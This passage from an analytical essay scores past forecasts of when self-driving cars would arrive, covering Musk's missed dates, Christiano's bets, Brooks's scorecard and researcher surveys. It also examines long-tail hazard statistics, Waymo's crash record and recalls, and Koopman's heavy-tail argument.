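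All eight of Musk's forecasts in Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's table, including the 2023 one, have now failed if the standard is a private car that needs no supervision. A well-calibrated forecaster would miss about one in a hundred forecasts made at 99%. In November 2025 Musk was still saying unsupervised driving was "a few months away". Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a chance from a short record, gives about a one in ten chance of success after eight failures and no successes. The formula ignores what Tesla has built since, and ten million driverless miles justify an estimate above one in ten, but not one of 99%, because Tesla's cars drove those miles in chosen parts of two states.

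Musk's other remarks at the meeting were also at odds with his confidence. He admitted that Tesla had not finished the software it needs before ordinary people can own a Cybercab. One unsolved problem is how to free a car that gets stuck, because Musk thinks it would be dangerous to let every owner move one remotely. He also said availability would depend on regulators. The forecast has the same weakness as his 2015 one, because Tesla could announce at the end of 2027 that the software works everywhere even if almost nobody outside the company had been able to try it.

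Musk's forecasts about regulators have also slipped. In January 2026 he expected Europe and China to approve Tesla's supervised system in February. In December, 刘 reports, he was hoping for EU-wide and Chinese approval that month, although nine EU countries had approved it individually by then.

Since December 2015 Musk's date for full autonomy has moved back ten years, from 2017 to 2027.

### Scoring the old dates

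A forecast's lateness is the time between the end of the promised year and the day the promised thing existed. If it still doesn't exist, we can only give a minimum. For forecasts about "many cities", we also have to decide how many is enough. Ten is a reasonable choice, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano used it for a bet in 2016.

Someone might have predicted in August 2016, when Ford made its announcement, that self-driving cars would arrive by 2021. If a public driverless service in one city is enough, the forecast was too cautious, because Waymo opened one near Phoenix in October 2020. If the forecaster meant service in ten American cities, that came in February 2026, which is five years late counting from 2021, or four years and two months late counting from the end of that year. If the forecaster meant a car that a person can buy and send anywhere, it has not arrived, and no one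 can say how late it will be.

The table does the same for the three most popular deadlines, as of early December 2026, always allowing the whole of the promised year.

| What "self-driving cars" means | When it happened | Promised for 2017 | Promised for 2020 | Promised for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A demonstration drive | Before 2016, with a co-driver on board | Met | Met | Met |
| Driverless rides for the public in one city | October 2020 | 2 years 9 months late | On time | Early |
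| Driverless service in ten US metropolitan areas | February 2026, partly by invitation | 8 years 2 months late | 5 years 2 months late | 4 years 2 months late |
| A car on sale that drives itself anywhere | Not yet | At least 8 years 11 months late | At least 5 years 11 months late | At least 4 years 11 months late |
| Driverless cars as a large share of traffic | Not yet | At least 8 years 11 months late | At least 5 years 11 months late | At least 4 years 11 months late |

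The prediction in the last row is the furthest from coming true. Californians drive about 80 billion miles in a quarter, so Waymo's 33.3 million come to about one mile in 2,400, and the cars carried no passengers for nearly half of those miles. Even the 20,000 cars that Waymo wants by the end of 2027 would be a very small share of national traffic.

Measuring the error in years makes short forecasts look better than they were. The August 2016 forecaster allowed nearly five and a half years for something that took nine and a half by the ten-city standard, a little under twice as long. In December 2015, Musk allowed about two years for something much harder, and even the ten-city standard took ten years to meet, five times as long. Underestimating a job by half is an ordinary engineering mistake, but an error that large suggests Musk did not know what kind of job it was.

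The table scores the technology as a whole, and most of the companies did worse. Cruise reached three cities three years after GM's deadline, and GM later closed the business. Ford never ran a driverless service, so its forecast about itself was wrong rather than late, even though Waymo had succeeded by 2026. Musk predicted a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020. Six years after that deadline, Waymo's whole fleet is less than 0.5% of that number.

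Some forecasts were fairly accurate. Google met its 2020 target, if "commercialise" is read loosely, and the ten-city date falls within the 2025 to 2030 range that established carmakers expected in December 2015. Their estimate could still prove too early if they meant private cars, but the range doesn't end until 2030.

### "It failed" and "it was only late"

Waymo carries hundreds of thousands of paying riders a week with nobody at the wheel, and by its own figures has about a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers over the same distance. Many people concluded around 2020 that self-driving had failed, and some still think so, but the technology works. Only particular companies and promises failed, such as the promise that most Lyft rides would be driverless by 2021.

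The robotaxi promises were mostly right except for their dates, if one ignores which companies made them. But nobody has yet built the promised car that its owner can send anywhere, and robotaxis are limited evidence about such a car because they still rely on remote staff. In the third quarter, Waymo's remote staff in California had to help a stopped car 161,824 times, or about once every 200 miles. A taxi company can pay staff to do that within its own districts, but a private owner far from any depot would have to rely on the software.

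## Did people in the field believe the dates?

Executives named most of the missed dates, though people often describe the misses as a failure of "the experts". The engineers and researchers who left a record of their own views were usually more cautious, and a few were too cautious.

### Christiano's bets

The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2023) lost money betting on self-driving cars and described the loss in a post on the forum LessWrong. In early 2016 he bet at even odds that self-driving ride services would be available in ten American cities by July 2023. In April 2016 he put the probability at 60%. He went on to make about a dozen such bets because everyone he talked to disagreed with him.

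They worked in technology companies, universities and the self-driving industry. Most thought that even 50% was too high, and the three who worked on self-driving cars said it seemed crazy. Christiano had spent only 10 to 20 hours on the subject, but he thought they were too sure that current limitations would last, since seven years is a long time. He was the optimist in these conversations, yet in the year when Ford promised a high-volume robotaxi for 2021, he saw a 40% chance that ten cities would still not have the service in mid-2023.

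Christiano's confidence fell to between 50% and 60% in mid-2017 and below 50% in 2018. When the deadline came, he thought only Waymo's service in Phoenix might meet the standard. A reader pointed out that Cruise was operating in three cities and had announced or seemed to be planning five more. Others replied that some of these didn't count because of waiting lists and night-only hours. Christiano would have lost even if all eight had counted.

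The bets are limited evidence of what Christiano's opponents believed. Betting against an event at even odds makes sense for anyone who puts its chance below 50%, so an opponent might have believed 45% or 2%. The opponents were also people Christiano happened to know, and he was reporting the industry's scepticism seven years later. But those who took the bets had money at stake and no car to sell, so their bets are better evidence of what people believed than a speech to investors.

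In hindsight, Christiano thinks that 30% to 40% would have been a reasonable estimate and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. The Brier rule, a standard way of scoring probabilities, seems to conflict with this judgment. The score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a 50% forecast always scores 0.25.

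| Forecast for ten cities by July 2023 | Score, since it did not happen | Score if it had happened | Average score if the true chance was 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.23 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.29 |

Christiano's 60% forecast scored worse than a refusal to guess, while the 10% forecast scored very well. But a 0% forecast would have scored even better, though it would have been absurdly confident in 2016. The last column supports Christiano's view. If the true chance was 35%, both forecasts were wrong by 25 percentage points and would do equally badly over many similar events. The score for a single event depends mostly on whether it happened.

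The result is modest evidence in favour of the sceptics. A sceptic who said 10% had given a 90% chance to what happened, while Christiano had given it 40%. Someone who had trusted them equally beforehand should now favour the sceptic by 9 to 4. Losing a dozen bets doesn't make the evidence stronger, because the bets all depended on nearly the same event.

### His second forecast

In the comments under his post, Christiano gave a new median forecast of two and a half years until the public could hail a self-driving car in ten of the 50 largest American cities, which would have been January 2026. Waymo reached its tenth metropolitan area about a month later, on 24 February 2026.

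Waymo's ten cities match Christiano's criteria only loosely. Orlando is not among the 50 largest cities if one counts only people within the city limits, though Zoox's service in Las Vegas can take its place because Christiano did not require one company to serve all ten. A bigger problem is that Waymo was still choosing its riders in the four cities it added that day. If any adult must be able to hail a car, the count did not reach ten until later in 2026 at the earliest.

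Christiano also gave a median of three and a half years, or January 2027, for a harder version in which the service must cover more than half of the commutes within each city, allowing for bad weather. He had first typed two years and two and a half years for the two versions, but he raised both within a minute of posting and told readers to take that as a sign of how stable the forecasts were. Coming so close was therefore partly luck. Still, he said he knew nothing about the field beyond public announcements, and he did far better than Musk, who that year was again predicting full autonomy within months.

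### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded a company that has put 55 million cleaning robots in homes, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018. He promised to review them every year until 2050. Most say that something will happen "no earlier than" a given year. The table shows five from Brooks (2026), *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, with verdicts that assume a driverless car can have remote assistance.

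| What Brooks predicted | No earlier than | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| A driverless taxi service in one major US city, with fixed stops and limits on weather and hours | 2021 | Waymo opened near Phoenix in October 2020 | Slightly too slow, if a suburb counts |
| Wider services in ten major US cities | 2025 | Waymo reached ten areas in February 2026 | Right |
| The same in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | 2028 | Waymo was in fifteen areas by October 2026 | Very likely right |
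| Pick-up and drop-off anywhere within part of a major US city | 2032 | Waymo offered roughly this in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | About eight years too slow |
| Service on every street in Greenwich Village, New York, and Cambridgeport, near Boston | 2035 | Not yet | Open |

Brooks's ten-city prediction was good. He made it a month after GM told investors it would have fleets in several dense cities in 2019. In spring 2019, when Musk was predicting a million Tesla robotaxis for the following year, *AGI Has Been Delayed* (Brooks, 2019) repeated Brooks's forecast of zero for the end of 2020, which was correct.

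"No earlier than" predictions are easy to get right, though. "No earlier than 2028" is correct whether the event happens in 2028, in 2090 or never, and a forecaster can make such a prediction safer by choosing a later year. Brooks also gave no probabilities. His list can therefore be used to check whether he was too pessimistic, but it gives little indication of when he expected most of these things to happen.

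In January 2026, Brooks judged that his predictions had held up well and had been a little too optimistic overall. This judgment depends on how he treats the San Francisco service. He concedes that it "looks and feels like" what he had given a date of 2032, but puts it in a special category for things that resemble an early arrival without being what people had promised. His main reason is that remote staff help the cars. He also complains that Waymo chooses where to pick him up and rarely drops him right at his house.

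The objection about remote staff has some merit. When a power cut put out many of San Francisco's traffic lights on 20 December 2025, Waymo's cars sent remote staff requests to confirm what to do at some of the dark junctions. The requests piled up, and waiting cars blocked the streets. But Brooks's test has become stricter over time. In 2019 he named three conditions for an autonomous taxi: no safety driver on board, paying passengers who choose where to go, and ordinary streets shared with human drivers. In a note added to his table in January 2019 and reprinted in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, he also ruled out remote driving by a human. Waymo's San Francisco service meets all of these conditions, including the last, because its remote staff advise the software and do not steer. By January 2021 Brooks was refusing to count a service with any remote overseer.

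Brooks's 2021 scorecard lists "no earlier than 2022" for the first restricted taxi service, but his 2026 scorecard lists 2021, although he says he has not edited the original text. The difference matters little because Waymo opened its service in October 2020, before either year.

In the summer of 2026 Brooks retired the tables. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, he declared his 50-city prediction correct eighteen months early. For this prediction he agreed to count services with remote help, which was fair because it made the prediction harder for him to win, but counting them for his 2032 prediction would have made that one wrong. He argued that Waymo would double to ten cities in 2026 and could not then grow fivefold in 2027. By its own count Waymo had reached ten in February, and it had fifteen by October. He will probably still be right, because Waymo would need 35 more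 in about fourteen months, and in February it was talking of laying the groundwork for "20+ cities".

Brooks also underestimated how quickly Tesla would progress. In January 2026 he wrote that the Cybercab, its robotaxi without a steering wheel, was years from any realistic deployment and might never appear, but it was carrying passengers in Austin by September.

Other sceptics claimed too soon that they had been proved right. In January 2024, the Los Angeles Times column *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?*, which discussed Brooks's scorecard, said doubters had been vindicated when the authorities ordered robotaxis off the streets. The authorities had stopped Cruise, but Waymo kept operating and grew.

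### Urmson and Pratt

Chris Urmson led Google's self-driving project and once hoped that driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. By 2019 he was running Aurora, a self-driving start-up, and said that driverless cars would join the roads gradually "over the next 30 to 50 years". Brooks took this to mean that Level 5 was that far away, and argued that human-level AI must therefore be even further away.

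A reader replied to Brooks's post with longer quotations from Urmson's interviews. In one from April 2019, Urmson expected small deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in lasting 30 to 50 years. The small deployments began about eighteen months later, when Waymo opened to the public near Phoenix. In another interview that spring, he expected tens of thousands of self-driving vehicles on the road within five years, but Waymo had only about 4,000 in October 2026. So Urmson, whom people quote as a sceptic, was roughly right about when deployment would start and much too optimistic about how fast it would grow. His 30 to 50 years will not end until 2049 at the earliest, and that forecast is about driverless cars spreading through traffic, which only the boldest executives expected to be quick.

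Gill Pratt, the head of Toyota's research institute, said at the CES trade show in January 2017 that no company was close to Level 5. This contradicted much of the industry, which was then promising driverless cars by 2021, although many of those promises were for Level 4. He gave no date to check his claim against, but nearly ten years later there is still no Level 5 car.

### Surveys of AI researchers

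A survey is better evidence of what the field believed than individual sceptics, who are easy to find after a forecast has failed. The people running a survey choose whom to ask before they know the answers. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. In May and June 2016, 352 of them replied, about a fifth of those invited. As a group, they gave AI an even chance of outperforming human truck drivers by 2027.

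Respondents were asked when machines could be built to do the job better and more cheaply than people, and companies might take years after that to buy them. Even so, the researchers' date was six years later than the date Ford announced that August for a commercial robotaxi. The tasks differ somewhat, since a robotaxi company can choose a small, easy district, while truck drivers work on many kinds of road. Most respondents were also academics, and few can have known how well any company's prototype was doing. But their answers show that AI researchers as a group did not share the executives' confidence.

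It is too soon to check the 2027 estimate, but researchers surveyed later thought it was too early. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports two further rounds of the survey, with 738 respondents in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. Both groups expected truck driving to be automated later than the 2016 group had, though the 2023 group expected it sooner than the 2022 group. Estimates for 15 of the 18 other tasks that the paper compared with 2016 had also moved later.

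The wording also affected the answers. In all three surveys, people gave later dates when asked how likely an event was by a given year than when asked for the year by which it would reach a given probability. Grace and colleagues combined the two kinds of answer, so the 2027 figure is a rough average.

People who drove for a living doubted the short dates too. In interviews for *Moral and Social Ramifications of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), many Uber, Lyft and truck drivers accepted that automation was coming, but almost all thought it was at least ten years away. None had thought seriously about another career in case it came sooner. The estimate has held so far for most of them, but ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco were competing with robotaxis within about two years.

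### Why the public dates were earlier

Brooks and Christiano disagree about whether there was wild optimism about self-driving cars. Brooks says there was, based on a list of 21 predictions that he copied from a website in March 2017. By January 2021, twelve of them had passed their dates without coming true. Christiano, who had been listening to people in private, says that wild optimism does not match his experience. Both can be right if companies announced earlier dates than their engineers believed.

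GM described its robotaxis much more boldly to investors than in its petition to the safety regulator. The two statements do not strictly contradict each other, but only the petition would have helped an outsider judge how hard the job was.

The best-documented motive for announcing early dates is selling a feature in advance. Tesla took money for "full self-driving" years before the software could drive unsupervised, and an early date made the option worth more to a buyer. Brooks thinks many Tesla buyers paid for the software because they hoped to earn money from their cars as robotaxis. He admits that he believed the hype too, and his ten-city prediction assumed that people would also drive the robotaxis themselves. This shows that Musk had a reason to prefer early dates, but not that he disbelieved them.

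The share price is a likely motive, but the evidence is weaker. Brooks wrote in 2021 that Musk's robotaxi predictions had "certainly helped" Tesla's shares, but he offered no price data, and there were other reasons for the shares to rise in 2020. A proper test would compare how Tesla's shares and the rest of the market moved on the days of Musk's announcements. GM's executives presented their 2019 date to investors alongside promises of better profit margins, so they presumably hoped it would influence the share price.

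Customers can also push for earlier dates. In a March 2018 interview that Brooks's reader quoted, Urmson said that Aurora's partners "would like to see a 2020 or 2021 kind of time frame", and that the company was moving as fast as it could to support it. That date started as a customer's wish, but the public can't tell such a date from an engineer's estimate once it appears in a press release.

It is reasonable to suspect that companies named early dates to raise money, since a start-up that expects to earn nothing for fifteen years will struggle to find investors, but proving it would take internal documents. The large sums that investors paid do not prove that they believed the dates, because, as Christiano points out, even a modest chance of success could justify those sums. If a company has a 10% chance of becoming worth $30 billion, an investor can reasonably value it at up to $3 billion,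 minus a discount for the wait, while thinking that it will probably fail.

It is also conjecture that companies chose their dates to help them recruit. Engineers may prefer to join a project due to launch in three years, and Ford was doubling its Silicon Valley team when it announced its date in 2016, but that doesn't show that Ford chose the date to attract staff.

Even if every executive had been honest, the press could have made the industry look overconfident by quoting the boldest. Suppose twenty executives give their best estimates, which follow a bell curve averaging 2026, with about two thirds within four years of that average. The earliest estimate will typically be 2018 or 2019, so a reporter who quotes only that one will give readers a date seven or eight years before the group's average.

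Nobody seems to have measured how strongly reporters favoured early dates, but there are signs that they did. Business Insider's forecast of 10 million cars became the best known, while few people remember the established carmakers' more cautious consensus. Brooks found headlines that also exaggerated present achievements. One from December 2020 called the cars Cruise was testing in San Francisco "fully driverless", but according to the article beneath it, an employee in the passenger seat could stop the car.

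## What is the long tail, and how did it delay driverless cars?

The long tail is the many kinds of situation that are each rare but together common enough to determine whether a system is safe. On the road, they include a flooded lane, a mattress on the motorway and a police officer waving traffic through a red light. Engineers often blame the tail for the missed dates, because a car can handle everything it meets on an ordinary day and still be far too dangerous to drive without a human. How much delay the tail can explain depends on how many kinds of situation it contains and how quickly their frequency falls from the more common to the rarest.

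### What a faultless drive shows

Suppose a test car drives 100 miles without a mistake. If it failed three times per 100 miles on average, it would have about a 97% chance of getting through any one mile and about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of getting through all 100. The clean run is therefore good evidence that the car fails less often than that, but it can't show whether the car fails once in 200 miles or once in 200,000. After n miles without a failure, we can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 3/n per mile, a result known as the rule of three.

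American drivers have a police-recorded crash about once every 300,000 miles, according to national figures that Waymo cites. A car that drove the 100 perfect miles could therefore still fail 9,000 times as often as a human crashes. Most failures would not end in a crash, but if one in a hundred did, the car would crash 90 times as often as a person. The car would have to drive about 900,000 miles without a crash to show that it crashes no more often than people do.

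The rule also assumes that the test miles resemble the miles the car will drive later. A company that tests on a dry day and a familiar route learns less than the rule suggests. In about 2014, Andrej Karpathy, who led the development of Tesla's self-driving software from 2017 to 2022, rode around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that the drive was perfect and that he had concluded the technology was very close.

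### Heavy and thin tails

Engineers could, in principle, list every kind of situation that makes the car fail, from most common to rarest, and fix them in that order. The car's failure rate would then be the sum of the rates of all the situations not yet fixed. How quickly it fell would depend on how much of the total came from common situations and how much from rare ones.

In a heavy tail, the rates of successive hazards fall slowly. If the i-th most common hazard occurs at a rate proportional to 1/i², the second is a quarter as common as the first and the tenth is a hundredth as common. After engineers fix the k most common hazards, the combined rate of the rest is proportional to 1/(k+1)² + 1/(k+2)² + ..., which is about 1/k. Making the car ten times safer therefore takes ten times as many fixes.

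In a thin tail, each hazard is much rarer than the one before. If each is half as common, fixing the most common remaining hazard halves the failure rate, and three or four such fixes cut it tenfold, however safe the car already is.

| Cut in the failure rate | Fixes needed, heavy tail | Fixes needed, thin tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 6 | 4 |
| 100 times | 61 | 7 |
| 1,000 times | 608 | 10 |
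| 10,000 times | 6,079 | 14 |

Executives made their forecasts early on, when the two tails look much the same. With either tail, a team that fixes six hazards a month would make its car a hundred times safer within a year. The next hundredfold improvement would take little more than another month with a thin tail, but more than 80 years with a heavy one. GM assumed in its forecast for 2019 that progress would continue at the same rate, which a heavy tail would prevent.

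Engineers also have to find a hazard before they can fix it. A hazard that turns up once in a million miles takes about a million miles to find on average, and by the rule of three, the team must drive three million miles to be 95% sure of having met it. If a car fails once every 100 miles and has to reach one failure in 100,000, the team must fix 608 hazards with the heavy tail in the table, and the rarest of them turns up about once in 61 million miles. With the thin tail, the rarest of the ten turns up about once in 100,000 miles. The heavy tail therefore requires about 600 times as much driving for the same safety.

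More generally, the failure rate in this heavy tail falls with the square root of the miles driven, so cutting it tenfold takes a hundred times the driving. Perrone (2024), in *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines*, used a similar formula from reliability engineering, in which the failure rate is proportional to the miles driven raised to a negative power. A power of −0.5 corresponds to the 1/i² tail. With that power, Perrone calculated that a car that starts out having a fatal failure every 100 miles would need 4 trillion miles of driving, more than all Americans drive in a year, to reach one death per 100 million miles. With a power of −0.3, it would need a billion trillion miles.

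Perrone, who founded a company that makes driving software, chose these numbers as illustrations and did not fit them to data. They greatly overstate the danger of Waymo's cars, which had driven 271 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Even with the more optimistic exponent of one half, the formula implies that a fleet with that much experience would still kill more than one person per million miles. Waymo's cars have a crash that kills or seriously injures someone about once in 100 million miles.

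One reason for the mismatch is that engineers can fix several hazards at once. A car that learns to slow down for any object it cannot identify may be able to deal with the mattress, the ladder and the escaped horse. Engineers also do not have to wait for each hazard to turn up on the road. DNV, which certifies the safety of industrial systems, points out that almost all random tests may cover safe cases, and asks whether testers can concentrate on the dangerous ones and still estimate how often they occur. Simulation and closed test tracks also let testers concentrate on dangerous cases, but only those that somebody has thought of.

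More data may help less than hoped. Mobileye, which sells driving systems to carmakers, argues from a simplified mathematical model that neural networks learn more slowly when there is a heavy tail of rare situations and when a situation can have several right responses. Both are true of driving. Mobileye conjectures that real networks with many layers would do worse than its model, but has not shown this.

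### The march of nines

Engineers count reliability in nines. A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine, a system that works 99% of the time has two, and each further nine cuts the failure rate by a factor of ten. Karpathy calls the progress from demonstration to product a "march of nines", and claims that "every single nine is the same amount of work".

Karpathy thought that Tesla gained two or three nines in his five years there, or roughly one every two years. A car that had just passed the 100-mile test could be almost four nines short of the human crash rate, and at that pace it would need another seven to ten years to match it. Musk allowed two years in December 2015, so his forecast could have been far too early even if each nine was no harder than the last.

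Karpathy's claim that each nine takes the same amount of work fits the thin tail, at least if all fixes take about the same effort. In the heavy tail, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the one before. The claim could still hold there if a team became ten times as productive with every nine, through a larger fleet, better simulation and software that generalises from one hazard to many. But the claim leaves out the driving needed to find hazards. Even in the thin tail, the hazards behind each new nine are ten times as rare, so a fleet of constant size would need ten times as long to find them.

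The claim is Karpathy's impression as an experienced engineer, and he was not sure whether the number of nines was two or three. But it fits what is known of Waymo's timing. If the car that impressed Karpathy in 2014 was about four nines short, the heavy tail with a constant rate of fixes would have delayed Waymo for most of a century, but Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix about six years later. The starting figure is the weak point, because one perfect drive does not show how often the car failed in 2014.

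A reliability percentage also needs a unit, such as trips or miles. Tech Brew (2026) quotes Russell Ong, a manager at a company that labels unusual driving data for carmakers, as saying the industry has learned that the bar is closer to 99.997% than to 99.9%. If that means trips, then at 500,000 rides a week the lower standard allows 500 failed rides and the higher one allows 15. If it means miles, 99.997% is a failure about every 33,000 miles, which would be very poor if the failures were crashes but quite good if the car only stopped and asked for help.

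### How many miles would prove a car safe?

Deaths are so rare that the rule of three becomes a serious obstacle. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 study for the research institute RAND, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without killing anyone to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Americans were dying at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. Let R be the chance of getting through one mile without a death, which is 1 minus 0.0000000109. The chance of n such miles in a row is Rⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is no worse, n has to be large enough that a fleet with exactly the human rate would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

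Rⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(R) ≈ 3.0 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to establish an upper limit on the death rate. Kalra and Paddock calculated that measuring the rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths. At the human rate, that means 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

Google's test fleet drove itself about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, with safety drivers aboard and no fatal crashes. By the rule of three, that record could rule out only death rates more than 200 times that of human drivers. When Ford, Musk and others predicted dates for driverless cars, nobody could have known from driving alone that any car was safe enough, or how far short it fell.

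Safety engineers already knew this result. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on an engineers' mailing list, complained that the RAND study mentions neither of two aerospace papers that had reached it almost 25 years earlier. In the same discussion, Jones (2025) quoted Lorenzo Strigini, who co-wrote one of those papers. Strigini agreed with the conclusion but pointed out that the method assumes that neither the car nor the way people use it changes. Robotaxi companies keep changing the software and adding cities. Strictly, each update restarts the count unless we assume that it made nothing worse.

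However, Kalra and Paddock's figure is the number of miles needed to prove that a car is safe, and a car can be safe long before anyone can prove it. Regulators let robotaxis carry passengers without requiring 275 million miles, and Waymo opened to the public with far fewer. So the calculation explains why outsiders could not check the companies' confidence, but not why the cars were late. Crashes and injuries are also much more frequent than deaths, so a few million incident-free miles would be enough to compare those rates with human drivers'.

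### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. Waymo (2026) put the total at more than 220 million three months earlier. At that rate of about 50 million miles a quarter, it must have passed RAND's 275 million in July. RAND's test also requires that nobody has died, and a single fatal crash would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report deaths as a separate category, and says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant comparison.

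It does compare other crashes with those of human drivers in the same parts of the same cities. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo gives, and include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

| Kind of crash | Expected from human drivers over the same distance | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | About 58 | About 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | About 437 | About 80 | 82% |
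| Any reported injury | About 1,024 | About 183 | 82% |

Waymo made these comparisons itself, though other researchers can download the data and repeat them. They leave out freeways, and the cities get hardly any snow. The human figures include drivers who were drunk or looking at their phones, so the comparison shows that Waymo does better than the average driver but doesn't show whether it does better than a sober, attentive one. Many of the Waymo cars also had no one inside who could be hurt. Waymo replies that its figures count injuries to anyone involved in a crash, and that airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone, so empty cars cannot account for most of the difference.

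The independent evidence is less dramatic but supports the same conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American insurers. Its researchers read the reports of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars between 2021 and 2024 and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers.

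The reduction was 68% overall, but 76% in Phoenix and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that this study also excluded freeways, where human drivers have 22% of their police-reported crashes. The researchers also relied on their own judgment about what people report when they sorted the crashes.

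Even if there is a heavy tail, Waymo's cars, with help from remote staff, crash much less than human drivers do on city streets in good climates. But robotaxis still sometimes do things that few human drivers would.

### Three situations that caught robotaxis out

On 20 April 2026, about two months after Waymo took its first riders in San Antonio, one of its empty cars there came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away but nobody was hurt. The sensors had detected the water, so the error was in how the software responded.

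Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its cars that could drive without a human. As an interim remedy, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them off faster roads when those might flood. This made the cars safer by limiting where and when they could drive, but it didn't improve their ability to judge water. A taxi company can accept such limits for a few hours and lose some fares, but a car that its owner can send anywhere would have to handle flooded roads itself.

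The San Francisco power cut of December 2025 exposed a different weakness, one that appears only in large fleets. A single dark traffic light is a minor problem, but so many failed at once that the cars' requests for help overwhelmed Waymo's remote staff. Yoshida's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* describes how hundreds of robotaxis stalled across the city. A few dozen test cars would probably have got through the same power cut unnoticed. Adding up separate hazard rates, as in the table of fixes, misses failures like this one.

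In the autumn of 2026 a Waymo had a collision at a junction where an officer was directing traffic by hand. The car had followed the officer's directions until something temporarily blocked its view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its software on 6 November and filed a recall about two weeks later. The recall covered the whole fleet of 4,488 cars, and the fault was a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Officers, junctions and blocked views are all ordinary, and a human driver who briefly loses sight of an officer remembers that the officer is still there.

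### Koopman's argument

Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, made the best-known case that the tail is heavy. In slides for a NASA workshop, Koopman (2018) compared two imaginary cars that each meet an unsafe surprise once in a million miles. The first car faces 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles. A billion miles of testing would reveal every kind about ten times, and with luck the engineers would fix them all. The second faces 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles. The same testing would reveal only 1% of them, and fixing those would raise the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

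Both cars look equally safe before the test, and both companies put the same effort into it, but only one ends up with a better car. Fixing the hazards found in testing helps even less with this tail than with the 1/i² tail, which begins with some common hazards whose removal improves safety. Koopman's post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018) concluded that a heavy tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety just by driving, failing and fixing. Koopman did not claim to have measured the tail, and the slide heading "Heavy Tail Distribution" is followed by a question mark.

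In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman argued that the list of hazards has no practical end. Many hazards are new combinations of familiar things. For example, if a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let the person cross if they want to, and go. If a road worker is holding the pole, the car should wait until the worker turns the sign to "slow". A car trained on thousands of examples of people, poles and stop signs may still confuse the two scenes. There are far more combinations than objects, and new combinations keep appearing.

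Koopman also doubts that fixes always work. He suspects that when one neural network handles everything from cameras to steering, engineers struggle to work out which training data would correct an unwanted behavior. He thinks cars that can handle enough of the long tail to drive without human help are "easily a decade away", if they are possible at all.

Koopman thinks companies have already given up on doing so and use remote assistants for the situations their cars can't handle. That only works if the car knows when to ask, the assistant understands the scene, there is enough time to act and the assistant makes no mistake. The three incidents partly support his view. The car in San Antonio drove into the water without waiting for advice, and in San Francisco there were too few people to answer requests. But Koopman also writes that the news about robotaxis makes it obvious that they do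 not yet handle enough rare situations for people to accept the remaining risk. Waymo's crash figures make that much less obvious. News reports don't measure how often strange failures happen, and a fleet that drives more than half a million miles a day will have them regularly even if it is much safer than human drivers.

### Was the tail really the obstacle?

Koopman defines an edge case as anything missing or scarce in the car's training data. He adds that, by definition, a car that makes a mistake has met an edge case unless its equipment is faulty. This definition makes sense for an engineer deciding what to train on next, but it can't be used to test whether edge cases delayed driverless cars, because every software failure counts as one. A test would have to separate hazards that are rare on the road from common ones that engineers have not yet solved.

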